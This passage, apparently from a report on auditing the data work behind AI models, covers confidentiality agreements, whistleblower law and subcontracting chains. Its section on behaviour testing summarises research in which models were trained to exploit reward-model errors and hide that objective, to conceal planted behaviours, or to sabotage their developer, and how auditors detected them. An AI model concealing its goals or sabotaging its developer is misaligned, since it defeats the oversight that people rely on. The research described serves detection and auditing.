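2. Auditing those values requires evidence of how they arose.
3. Confidentiality keeps that evidence from auditors.
4. No other source replaces it.

Therefore, confidentiality reduces auditability.

The conclusion is about degree, so it could be true even if many useful audits remain possible. The evidence for premise 1 is fairly good for guidelines, filters and whole pools of workers, but weak for any one worker. Premises 3 and 4 depend on contracts, vendors' files and leaks. An agreement that stops a worker from talking to a journalist doesn't in itself stop the developer from showing the guidelines to an auditor. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors sign confidentiality agreements, as financial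 auditors do, so developers can safely give them more access. A regulator that can demand documents might not need the developer's consent.

Premise 2 is a claim about what an audit of values has to involve, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

### The case for testing behaviour alone

A model's values show in its behaviour, so it seems that an auditor should need to examine only that. A user in distress needs a good answer, whether the person who rated similar answers lived in Nairobi or Ohio. An auditor could test those answers without knowing who the raters were, just as a crash test doesn't require a list of the car's engineers.

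*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system. Black-box testing works regardless of what is inside the model, and auditors can use it to look for problems before they occur in practice. AI is also unusually easy to test this way. An auditor can run a loan application through a model a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which can't be done with a human loan officer.

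Records of data work can be incomplete or false, and even accurate ones may not predict much about a model. Members of the same group disagreed so often in the experiment by Ali and colleagues that an auditor who read that 60% of a workforce was male would have learned very little about the model.

Google made a related argument in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but more recent experiments provide some support for it.

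### The hidden-objective exercise

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, even by exploiting those models' errors, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that found the objective could examine the model's internals and search its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

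The failure of the team that had only prompts suggests that prompts alone are not enough, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be that team. The successful teams had both the internals and the data, so their result doesn't show which helped more.

Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, but AI agents can start fresh each time. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the same objective in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for interpreting the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to success. The researchers had developed the agents on this same exercise, so the rates may overstate how well the agents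 would do on other models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got a rather different result in *AuditBench*, with many more models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models, which they also trained not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which raised this to 58%, was a black-box tool in which a helper model wrote varied text openings for the model under investigation to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did less well than the black-box tool, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

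Some prompting methods can recover hints about training. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting. When it could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew where to look.

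These results are encouraging for behaviour testing, but the 58% figure is generous because the investigator had ten guesses at each behaviour, and an attempt counted as successful if any of them was right. None of its tools searched the training data, so the comparison leaves out a method that had mattered in the earlier exercise.

The investigator's success also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. It averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and had tougher training against confessing. Data workers mainly supply examples and judgements about examples, so values that come from their work may be closer to those in the hardest group. However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and today's best models would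 probably do better.

Auditors can already catch more blatant problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined five models. The pair identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour.

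None of this work tested whether knowing about data workers helps auditors. The extra information in the 2025 exercise was access to training data and the model's internals, and did not include the workers' identities, their guidelines or their discarded judgements. The researchers had planted the objective themselves, so there was no workforce behind it to investigate. A direct test would give one team the guidelines and discarded judgements, give another only the finished comparisons, and see which team understood the model better. Without such a test, the idea that labour records would help auditors find hidden behaviour is a reasonable guess.

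### What behaviour tests leave out

An auditor can test only a tiny fraction of the situations that a model will meet. If a chatbot gives no harmful answer in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because a chatbot with that rate would pass all 3,000 only 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). There could still be up to about 1,000 harmful answers in a million conversations. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, but auditors usually have to invent theirs.

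Records can help an auditor decide what to test. If everyone who rated medical answers lived in the United States, it would be worth checking what the chatbot tells a patient in Kenya. If the rule against diagnosing absent people took effect halfway through a project, the auditor could look for cases where the older judgements still have an effect. But the records aren't necessary for this, because an auditor with enough time and imagination might have tried the same prompts anyway.

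How to repair a fault depends more directly on its cause. If the chatbot keeps diagnosing people's fathers, the guidelines may be missing a rule, the workers may have ignored one, or a filter may have removed the cautious votes. Each needs a different remedy. Casper and colleagues warn that simply training the model on better answers to the prompts that went wrong can leave the underlying problem in place.

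Because the developer makes the repair, it could investigate the cause privately and let outsiders test the result. An outside auditor needs the records only if the audit includes checking the repair. There is a good case for including this check, since a developer could otherwise train the model to pass the auditor's known tests and change little else.

Behaviour tests cannot show who decided how a chatbot should answer. Imagine two chatbots that give identical answers to every prompt. A representative panel of the public settled the difficult cases for one, and twelve employees of the developer settled them for the other. Any behaviour test will give the same result for both. Yet many people would accept a rule about, say, how to discuss abortion from the panel and object to the same rule from the employees. In Coyne's terms, the panel has authority, and a developer that claims such authority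 for its workers is making a claim about how it chose them. Someone who cares only about outcomes can reasonably dismiss this difference, but if it doesn't matter, the developer shouldn't advertise it.

Premise 2 is too broad, since an auditor can establish a good deal about a model's values without knowing how they arose. The premise does hold for claims about the values' origin, such as that doctors wrote the rules or that the raters represented the public. An auditor who can't see the records has to judge these claims "undecidable", however well the model behaves. Withholding a worker's name from the auditor usually does little harm, but withholding the make-up of the pool, the guidelines or the rejected work can make a claim about origin impossible to check.

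## Confidentiality agreements and their legal limits

Many data workers have promised not to reveal the guidelines they followed, so a provenance auditor cannot rely on asking them for the information the audit needs most. A confidentiality agreement, usually called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids a person to reveal specified information, often even after the job has ended. It can be a separate contract or a clause in a longer one. HumanSignal, which runs the labelling platform Label Studio, tells its contractors to "treat all project materials, guidelines, and data as confidential".

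A nondisclosure agreement binds only the people who sign it, so a worker's agreement with a vendor does not prevent the developer from showing its guidelines to an auditor. The worker's agreement becomes an obstacle mainly when the developer refuses to show them, or when the auditor wants to check the developer's account against someone else's.

### How NDAs differ from other restrictions

Trade-secret law applies even to people who have signed nothing. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A rubric that took a tax lawyer a week to write could qualify. The length of a night shift almost certainly couldn't, since hundreds of workers know it and a rival would gain little from knowing it. An NDA can cover both, but breaking an NDA is normally just a breach of contract, while stealing a trade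 secret can be a crime, with up to ten years in prison under American federal law.

A non-disparagement term forbids criticism, whether or not the criticism reveals anything confidential. A worker who writes online that a vendor's advertised pay is an insult discloses no secret but may still have broken such a term. Companies often use non-disparagement and confidentiality terms together. The telecom retailer Prime Communications offered departing employees an agreement with a non-disparagement term meant to be "as broad as possible", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026). The agreement's confidentiality clauses also barred them from discussing it or contacting other employees.

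A non-compete term forbids working for a rival. The screenwriter who worked on four platforms in three months could not have done so under a strict non-compete, but an NDA would have allowed it as long as the screenwriter took nothing confidential from one platform to another.

Confidentiality terms can dominate a work contract. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, calls European content moderators' contracts "NDAs disguised as work contracts".

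### How five moderators obtained their own papers

Outsiders rarely see a data worker's NDA, and the worker may not have a copy either. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how two workers got theirs from Sama through access requests under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation normally has one month to reply to a request, or three in complex cases.

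Five former content moderators took part as co-researchers. Three had worked for Teleperformance, an outsourcing firm based in Paris, and two for Sama, which is based in San Francisco and has offices in the Netherlands. Each first listed the data their employer had collected about them at work, and a data protection specialist helped them turn the lists into requests. They began by asking only whether the company held data about them. Once it confirmed that it did, they asked for particular kinds. When something was missing, they sent up to three reminders, the last of which invoked their fundamental rights.

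The exchange lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Both companies initially replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR, and gave at least partial answers only when the workers insisted. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that the GDPR covers any organisation that processes personal data flowing into or out of the EU. The regulation's scope is narrower than that. It covers processing that is part of the activities of an EU establishment or that concerns people who are in the EU. The study therefore does not show that a court would have made the companies answer.

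Teleperformance was the harder of the two to deal with. The preset options on its online form made workers request access to their data and a portable copy separately. Its replies came from an address that didn't accept mail, and one contained a broken link. It first sent one worker a policy on how long it keeps data instead of any data. Later it gave all three workers a link to their payslips, but two could no longer log in and the other couldn't download anything. One of the three received a contract, one received an appointment letter setting out the terms of the job, and one received neither.

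Teleperformance told one worker that Kenyan law requires it to keep employment data for five years. It told another that it had deleted appraisals, attendance records, access logs and camera footage, and that it does this once an account has been inactive for more than 12 or 20 months. If it follows that schedule, an auditor who arrived two years after a worker left would find no attendance records from which to calculate hourly pay.

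Sama let the workers email its data protection officer and sent much more, including contracts, background checks, warning letters and the NDAs. The two workers had done similar jobs, but their files differed. One lacked a performance rating, some payslips and the second page of the NDA, which contained clauses 4 to 11 of 17. Sama supplied that page only after a second request. No other follow-up request produced additional material.

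The papers are useful evidence for a labour audit. Teleperformance hired one worker as a Swahili customer representative and said orally that the job was only translation, but the worker also moderated content and trained newcomers. An auditor who searched the company's contracts for moderators would have missed this person. A Sama document describing the scope of the work mentioned "reports of potentially abusive content" but did not use the words "content moderation".

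Access requests are much less useful for a provenance audit. Sama's files included training certificates and rules for working from home, but no guidelines for judging content. An access request covers data about the worker, and a general rule for handling violent videos isn't data about anyone in particular.

Five people from two companies are too few to show what is typical, especially since all five had already spoken publicly about their work. All five were also content moderators, and people who rank chatbot answers may sign different agreements. The study lists the two Sama workers under Nigeria, but their NDAs name Samasource Kenya Limited and Samasource Kenya Private Limited, and their files include work permits. They were probably Nigerians working in Kenya, so their documents provide little evidence of Sama's practice in Nigeria. Data workers have since brought complaints against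 Scale AI too. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) describes these as an accusation of spying.

### The clauses of Sama's NDA

Sama's non-disclosure agreement is "mutual," the kind two companies sign before discussing a deal. A moderator has few secrets for Sama to keep, so in practice the duty of confidentiality falls on the moderator.

Clause 1 defines confidential information to include information about employees, personally identifiable information and anything related to the company's operations. Tighanimine and colleagues read the clause as stopping workers from disclosing their own hours, tasks and performance standards. A court might read it more narrowly, but nearly every record that an auditor of data work needs relates to the vendor's operations. The clause could therefore cover the guidelines, a manager's answer to a question about them, the number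 of Kenyans on a project and the reasons for rejecting someone's work.

Under Clause 6, workers' duty of confidentiality continues for five years after their contract ends. Developers replace their models much faster than that, so an audit of any model still in use will almost certainly take place within that period.

Clause 7 entitles the company to ask a court for money and for an injunction, which is an order requiring the worker to do something or stop doing it. A judge would still decide whether to grant the injunction, but opposing the request takes a lawyer. The two Sama workers earned 60,000 Kenyan shillings (about $460) a month, including an allowance.

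The copy of the agreement that Sama first gave one worker was missing the page with clauses 6 and 7, possibly because of a scanning error. Until the second request, the worker could not have learned from the document how long the duty of confidentiality lasted or what the company could do about a breach.

### Workers who declined to talk

The labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 people in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), its report on data workers. In Colombia, 75 of the 105 people it approached (71%) declined to speak, as did 68 of 110 (62%) in Kenya. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (2025) reports that organisers and union leaders blamed NDAs. Ephantus Kanyugi of Kenya's Data Labelers Association told Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, who wrote the paper and both work with Equidem, that workers arrive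 "shaking, terrified by what they've signed".

The organisers may well be right that NDAs led workers to refuse interviews, but nobody measured this. The figures include neither the refusers' own reasons nor a comparison group of workers who had signed no NDA. People also turn down interviews because they are tired, distrust strangers or don't want to relive what they have seen, and many ordinary surveys have higher refusal rates. Organisers probably hear most often from the most worried workers. According to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), the Data Labelers Association also campaigns against harsh NDAs, though many speakers at one of its events withheld their full names, which suggests that the fear is real.

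To test whether NDAs keep workers silent, researchers could randomly split the workers they approach into two groups and give one group a lawyer's letter explaining what they may legally say. If they do, more of the workers who get the letter should agree to talk.

Refusals on this scale are a problem for auditors, whatever their cause. At the Colombian rate, an auditor would have to approach 105 people to get 30 interviews, and at the Kenyan rate about 79. The 30 who agreed would no longer be a random sample. They might be angrier than their colleagues, or have left the industry and have less to lose.

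### Forbidden, enforceable and feared

There can be large differences between what an NDA forbids, what a court would enforce and what a worker believes, as the case of therapy shows. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes a worker who said her NDA barred her from explaining her job even to her psychotherapist. She told the therapist she worked for a call centre, and the counselling did not help. A moderator in Colombia, quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025), had nightmares about the content but feared that mentioning it in therapy would violate the NDA.

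Read literally, a definition like Sama's covers a moderator's conversation with a therapist about the videos they watch at work, because those videos are related to the company's operations. But the agreement would be hard to enforce in that case. The company would have to find out about a private session with someone who has a professional duty of secrecy, then persuade a judge that the session had harmed it. Judges in common-law countries, including Kenya, have discretion over injunctions, and courts in those countries have long been reluctant to protect a secret that conceals wrongdoing. A judge seems very unlikely to order a traumatised worker to stop talking to a therapist.

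A worker has to decide whether to speak long before any judge rules on the agreement, and perhaps without a copy of it. A company can also end someone's job without going to court. Tighanimine and colleagues found that Sama had renewed one worker's contract for a single week. An employer using contracts that short can drop a worker who speaks out by letting the contract expire.

Swedish journalists who interviewed Sama's annotators about footage from Meta's smart glasses did not name them, because the workers could lose their jobs for breaking their confidentiality agreements, according to an excerpt on skybrian-links. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and the workers who lost their jobs got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, AI Directory reports. Whether or not the interviews influenced Meta's decision,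 a data worker elsewhere in Nairobi could reasonably conclude that talking is dangerous, regardless of whether a court would enforce the confidentiality agreement.

Better legal information would remove only some of the fear, because a lawyer can reassure a moderator about talking to a therapist but can't promise that the client will stay.

### Which laws protect a worker who speaks

The U.S. Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives any individual, including a contractor, immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality contracts, including those with contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't collect extra damages or legal fees from that worker in a federal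 trade-secret case.

The immunity covers liability under trade-secret law but does not mention breach of contract. The officials must be federal, state or local, so disclosures to a Kenyan labour inspector, a journalist or a private auditor are not covered. The disclosure must also concern a suspected violation of law, so the immunity does not protect a worker who reports a guideline only because they think it will make a chatbot cruel.

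Section 7 of the US National Labor Relations Act gives non-supervisory employees the right to discuss pay and working conditions and to act together to improve them, even without a union, as the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) explains. A rater employed by an outsourcing firm in Ohio can therefore compare wages with a colleague even if they have signed an NDA. But the act doesn't cover independent contractors, who make up most of the workforce on crowdwork platforms and expert marketplaces.

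The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, has applied it to several kinds of secrecy. It found that a Vermont software company had illegally dismissed four employees in a dispute over a spreadsheet for sharing salaries, and a federal appeals court enforced part of its order in May 2026, according to an NLRB case summary (2026). According to a later NLRB summary (2026), a majority of the Board ruled in August that an employer could forbid staff to discuss the content and outcome of an arbitration (a private alternative to going to court), but all members agreed that the employer couldn't forbid them to mention that one existed.

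Under the National Labor Relations Board's (NLRB) 2023 *McLaren Macomb* decision, an employer breaks the law simply by offering a departing employee an agreement with overbroad confidentiality or non-disparagement terms. The Board applied this rule to Prime Communications in April 2026. Two of the three members said they were open to reconsidering the rule, according to the NLRB's summary for that week (2026).

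The rule may not last. In February 2025 the Board's general counsel withdrew the guidance on enforcing it, although the decision itself still stood, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026). Foley's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* reports that the current general counsel wants to challenge the decision. In September 2026 the Board's enlarged Republican majority overturned a precedent for the first time, one on workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

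*McLaren Macomb* also concerns agreements offered to departing workers, whereas data workers usually sign their NDAs when they start. *Stericycle* is more relevant to rules that apply during a job, and under it even a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful. Parsons Behle's *A New NLRB Majority and a Long List of Precedents* lists both decisions as vulnerable.

These rights haven't removed the worry even in the United States. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the non-profit TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15. It calls on companies to let workers organise without fear of breaching their NDAs.

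The Speak Out Act of 2022 covers contractors as well as employees, but only in disputes over sexual harassment or assault. It makes an NDA unenforceable in such a dispute if the parties signed it before the dispute arose. A moderator can use the act to speak about harassment by her supervisor, but normally not to describe the sexual videos she had to label.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more directly about AI but covers few data workers. It bars developers of the largest models from making contracts that stop a "covered employee" from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities (text on FindLaw). Section 1107 of the California Labor Code defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A danger is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause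 over a billion dollars in damage.

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 is protected against retaliation, but contractors are not, even though developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The protection also requires a contract under California law. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. New York's general whistleblower law is broader because it covers contractors, and it covers reports of dangers to the public even when no law is broken.

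SB 53's ban on gagging contracts applies to developers, so it doesn't cover a vendor's NDA with a worker, such as one between Sama and a moderator or between Mercor and an accountant. Even a developer's own employee couldn't normally use SB 53 to report that the company had falsely claimed doctors wrote its medical guidelines, because such a claim seldom concerns catastrophic risk.

European law covers more types of workers. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, the self-employed and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and no agreement can waive its protection. Unlike SB 53, it also protects relatives of the person who reports, as LawAI notes. It applies to breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, consumer protection and personal data, and the EU's AI Act adds breaches of its own rules to that list. Low pay or a bad guideline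 is not in itself a breach of these laws. The directive has no citizenship requirement, but a moderator dismissed in Nairobi by a Kenyan company would probably struggle to get a remedy from a European court.

The 2016 EU Trade Secrets Directive makes exceptions for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest, and for workers who give their representatives information the representatives need for their job. Like the American immunity, these exceptions are a defence against trade-secret claims but don't cancel every promise in an NDA.

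| Protection | Covers contractors? | Covers workers in Kenya or Colombia? | Can a worker use it to talk to a private auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity | Yes | Only against American trade-secret claims | No, only to officials, lawyers and courts |
| US labour law (section 7) | No | Generally no | Perhaps, about pay and conditions |
| US Speak Out Act | Yes | Only in American courts | Yes, about harassment or assault |
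| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, including subcontractors' staff | Possibly, but hard to use | Rarely, since reports normally go to the organisation or an authority |
| EU Trade Secrets Directive | Yes | Only against claims in European courts | Perhaps, to reveal wrongdoing |

Most of these laws are written for people who want to report an offence. An auditor may ask about something more routine, such as which version of the guidelines a worker used in March. A worker who answers is not reporting an offence, and so needs permission from the vendor or the developer.

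### Why companies want confidentiality

HumanSignal's instruction to its contractors gives no reasons, but employers in a dispute over workplace recordings argued that broad rights to record "put confidential business and customer information at risk", according to Parsons Behle's summary. Applied to data work, this argument has several parts, which justify different clauses of a confidentiality agreement.

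Vendors often work for rival developers at the same time. A rubric shows what a developer wants its next model to do better, and a contractor could easily carry it from one client's project to another's. This is a good reason to keep guidelines, rubrics and task designs from competitors, and perhaps the client's name too. The reason weakens as the model ages, so it hardly justifies five years of confidentiality. It also doesn't justify hiding guidelines from an auditor who has signed an NDA.

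Data workers also see products before release. A leak could spoil a launch or help a competitor copy a feature, so a developer can reasonably require them to keep a product confidential until it comes out. After that, the project's existence is largely public.

Test questions need protection for longer. Developers measure models' abilities with sets of questions, many of them written by experts. If the questions and answers leak onto the web, later models may train on them and score well without being any better. So a ban on revealing the exact questions makes sense as long as the test is in use. A lawyer could still tell an auditor that she wrote 200 questions on tax and that the vendor paid for 150, because no model could learn the answers from that.

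Personal data is the best reason for strict confidentiality. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people working to improve OpenAI's models read real ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive. One user, who asked about his father's violent moods, did not expect a stranger to repeat the story. The GDPR requires vendors that process personal data for a client to bind their staff to confidentiality, so some form of NDA is compulsory. A five-year confidentiality term is too short for a story like this, which will be just as private in year six. Cox's report also shows the conflict between users' privacy and the public's interest in how companies use their data. Users learned from the leak that people read their chats, but it also exposed real prompts to a journalist.

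None of these reasons justifies forbidding workers to discuss their own hours and pay. Mercor prints its rates in public job listings, which weakens the argument that vendors must keep pay secret to stop competitors from poaching staff. The listings don't show unpaid waiting time, so an auditor still has to ask the workers about it. Protecting users doesn't require workers to hide what their job involves either. A moderator can tell a therapist that she watches beheadings without identifying anyone in the videos.

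Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee want to restrict NDAs to proprietary data, which would free workers to describe their working conditions and make labour audits considerably easier. The change would help provenance audits less, because developers would presumably count their guidelines as proprietary, and workers would still need the developers' permission to show them to an auditor.

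## Subcontracting and who holds which records

The developer's permission is of little use to an auditor if the developer doesn't have the records. When work is subcontracted, the developer hires a vendor, the vendor passes some of the work to another company, and that company hires the people who do it. Each company keeps the records it needs for its own part. Even without confidentiality agreements, an auditor might not find one person who knows which worker judged an answer, under which guidelines and for how much money.

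A developer can release a worker from an NDA with a short letter, but the release will not let an auditor reassemble a record split among three companies if those companies used different ID numbers or one of them has deleted its part.

### An invented chain

Suppose a developer contracts with a large vendor, known as the prime vendor, for 100,000 preference comparisons about family conflicts. The prime vendor gives 60,000 to its own freelancers and passes the other 40,000 to an outsourcing firm in Nairobi. Amina, an employee there, gets the pair of answers about the father with violent moods and picks the cautious one.

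The developer's database contains the prompt, both answers, the choice and the version of the guidelines, but identifies the source only as "batch 112". The prime vendor knows that it sent batch 112 to a firm in Nairobi. That firm's task log shows that employee 306 judged this pair, and its payroll shows that employee 306 is Amina.

To trace a judgement to the person who made it, an auditor has to match the developer's database with the prime vendor's files, those files with the task log, and the log with the payroll. If 10% of entries fail to match at each step, and the failures are independent, the auditor can trace about 73% of the Nairobi comparisons (0.9³). If the firm has deleted its list of employee numbers, the auditor can't trace any of them, although an old headcount might still show how many Kenyans worked on the project.

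The chain splits up the money in the same way. Suppose the developer pays $3 per comparison, the prime vendor pays the Nairobi firm $1.20, and the firm pays Amina $2 an hour. She judges five pairs an hour, so she gets 40 cents for each, or 13% of what the developer paid. Neither Amina nor the developer knows the other's figure.

| Link | What it knows | What it may never learn | What can disappear when the contract ends |
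|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, answers, choices, guidelines, which judgements it kept | Who the workers were and what they earned | Contacts who can explain the vendor's batch numbers |
| Prime vendor | Prices, which firm did which batch, its own answers to questions about the guidelines | Who worked in Nairobi, why the developer rejected a batch | Access to the developer's software and shared chat channels |
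| Local firm | Names, hours, wages, training, complaints | Who the developer is, which model the data trained | The project team, old attendance data |
| Worker | How long the work really took, which rules confused people, what shortcuts they used | Which judgements the developer kept | Her login, and with it her task history and payslips |

Workers know some things that appear in no one's records. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes Brazilians who fact-checked posts for Meta through the vendor Appen. They had about 90 seconds per post and little guidance, and they often asked ChatGPT for the answer, though a database would presumably list the results as human judgements.

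Subcontracting can also help an auditor, because it creates more copies of some records. Guidelines are harder to keep secret when three companies have them than when only the developer does. The moderators who made access requests obtained copies of their contracts from Sama without Meta's help.

### Where the records were in real chains

In a sworn statement summarised in Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), a Sama executive said that Meta had outsourced content moderation to Sama's parent company, which subcontracted it to Sama's Kenyan company. The moderators did all their work in a Meta system called SRT, and the executive said it could not be done anywhere else. Sama kept the moderators' payslips in its own personnel system.

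The two sides disagreed about who supervised the work. The moderators said that SRT gave them their tasks and recorded their speed, accuracy and bathroom breaks. Sama said that its own managers tracked them. Grace, the Sama worker whom Arends interviewed, said that Sama itself ran only the time tracking, which is closer to the moderators' account.

Microsoft has a similar arrangement. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), its crowdwork system UHRS hosts the tasks, while vendors such as Clickworker and Appen register the workers, pay them and answer their questions. One Egyptian worker's pay went from UHRS to Clickworker, which held it for 39 days, then to PayPal and then to a card from the Egyptian post office. A labour auditor checking for late payment would need dates from at least two of these companies.

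In both cases the client's own system handled the judgements, and the vendors had the names and the payroll. Meta and Microsoft could hardly blame a vendor if their own software had no history of the tasks and rules, so subcontracting is a weak excuse for failing a provenance audit. It is a much bigger obstacle to a labour audit. This pattern may not hold everywhere. Katya took her instructions from Mercor in a Slack channel, and the client may never have seen what the supervisors there told people.

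### Finding the companies

An auditor has to know which companies to ask, and finding out takes research. For SOMO's map of vendors, Silva searched media reports, trade union statements and companies' own publications. Of the 30 vendors on the map, 18 appear to work with Amazon, 15 with Google and 15 with Microsoft. These counts total 48, so at least nine vendors appear to serve more than one of the three. An auditor could start with these shared vendors, but they also have the most reason to keep each client's project secret from the others.

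SOMO wrote to the five big buyers it studied and to Appen and Scale AI. Amazon referred to its supplier standards, and Appen said it had introduced pay rates that at least match local minimum wages. Scale AI defended its treatment of workers but did not confirm that it worked for Amazon. The map is incomplete, as Silva acknowledges, and it only lists suppliers, so it doesn't trace any piece of work to the people who did it.

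*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) started with the companies that had employed data workers. Three researchers and five members of the African Content Moderators Union looked up these companies and collected details from their websites. The union members' experience was essential because firms change their names and sometimes describe data work only as "call centre services".

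The team found 17 firms, ten of which had active operations in Africa, spread across 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Some of the others hire Africans remotely. The firms may also run ordinary call centres, so 43 could overstate the number of countries where they do data work. The team could identify the clients or their industries for only seven of the 17.

Workers' documents may not make clear which company employs them. A 2022 letter in the Kenyan court file extends a moderator's contract with "Samasource Delivery Center" but is signed on behalf of "Samasource EPZ Kenya Ltd". The NDAs that other workers obtained name two more Samasource companies. An auditor who sends a request to the wrong company could get a truthful reply that it has no such employee.

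Pidoux and colleagues also sent a questionnaire through the union's network and got 81 responses. The respondents were mostly former Sama moderators in Kenya. Of the 66 who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya, and of the 68 who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama. Of all 81, 67 were out of work, and only three had worked solely on data labeling. The researchers call the study exploratory and don't claim it is representative. Because the union is in conflict with these companies, it probably also reaches the people with the most complaints.

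The answers are still a useful warning that paperwork can be missing or misleading. Seven of 63 people said they had no contract at all. Fifteen named Facebook or Meta as a company they had worked for, four of them without naming any vendor. Twenty-seven of 61 had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 said they worked that long. An auditor who calculated hourly pay from the contracts would get too high a figure for some workers.

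### When a client changes vendors

Vendors often depend on a few clients, and a single client can account for 14 to 48% of a vendor's revenue, according to Silva. The clients don't depend on any one vendor because they spread their work over several and can move it quickly.

In 2024 Google, which accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue, announced that it was ending their contract. Appen's workers had been training the model now called Gemini. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to "new suppliers". Appen had to cut costs by $13.5 million and its staff by at least 100. Silva could not establish how many independent contractors lost their work.

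Silva doesn't report what happened to the project's records, but such a change could easily confuse an auditor. Suppose the old and new vendors each had 1,000 raters, and 300 people worked for both. The developer's data would contain 2,000 worker IDs for 1,700 people. Any estimate of how many people shaped the model, or how consistent each of them was, would be wrong unless both vendors helped match the lists, and the old vendor would no longer have much reason to help.

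Scale AI lost clients after Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of the company. Google quickly cut ties, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy and data, and other clients followed. Google had reportedly provided $150 million of Scale AI's income, about 20% of the total. A month later, Scale AI announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. It told SOMO that it was still independent and that Meta's investment had no connection to workers' earnings or opportunities.

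Some of the people and files that could explain how Google's models learned to behave may now be at a company half owned by a competitor. A client in that position has good reason to demand that the vendor delete the client's guidelines, but this would also remove the copy that an auditor could compare with the client's own.

Workers can stay together when a client changes vendors. Ahmad (2026) recounts in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* that when the outsourcing firm Cognizant stopped moderating content for Meta in 2020, it transferred most of its workforce in Hyderabad to another large firm. An auditor could still have found many of the old moderators there.

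In Nairobi, Sama's moderators lost their jobs in 2023 when the outsourcing firm Majorel took over the work. They alleged in court that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. Majorel replied that it alone set its recruitment criteria. If the moderators were right, the new team had no one at the start who remembered how the old team had interpreted the rules.

Sama's AI training work for Meta ended even more abruptly. Grace told Arends that Meta emptied the task queues around midnight on the night Swedish journalists published their report on Meta's glasses. Sama later tried to keep the work and failed, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). If Grace is right that Sama ran only the time tracking, the people in Nairobi could no longer look up what they had done the day before, even if Meta deleted nothing.

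### Who has to answer for the records

The law generally requires employers to keep records of pay and hours, so a dispute over who employs a data worker is partly about who must be able to produce those records. Meta and Google have both argued that the vendor is the employer.

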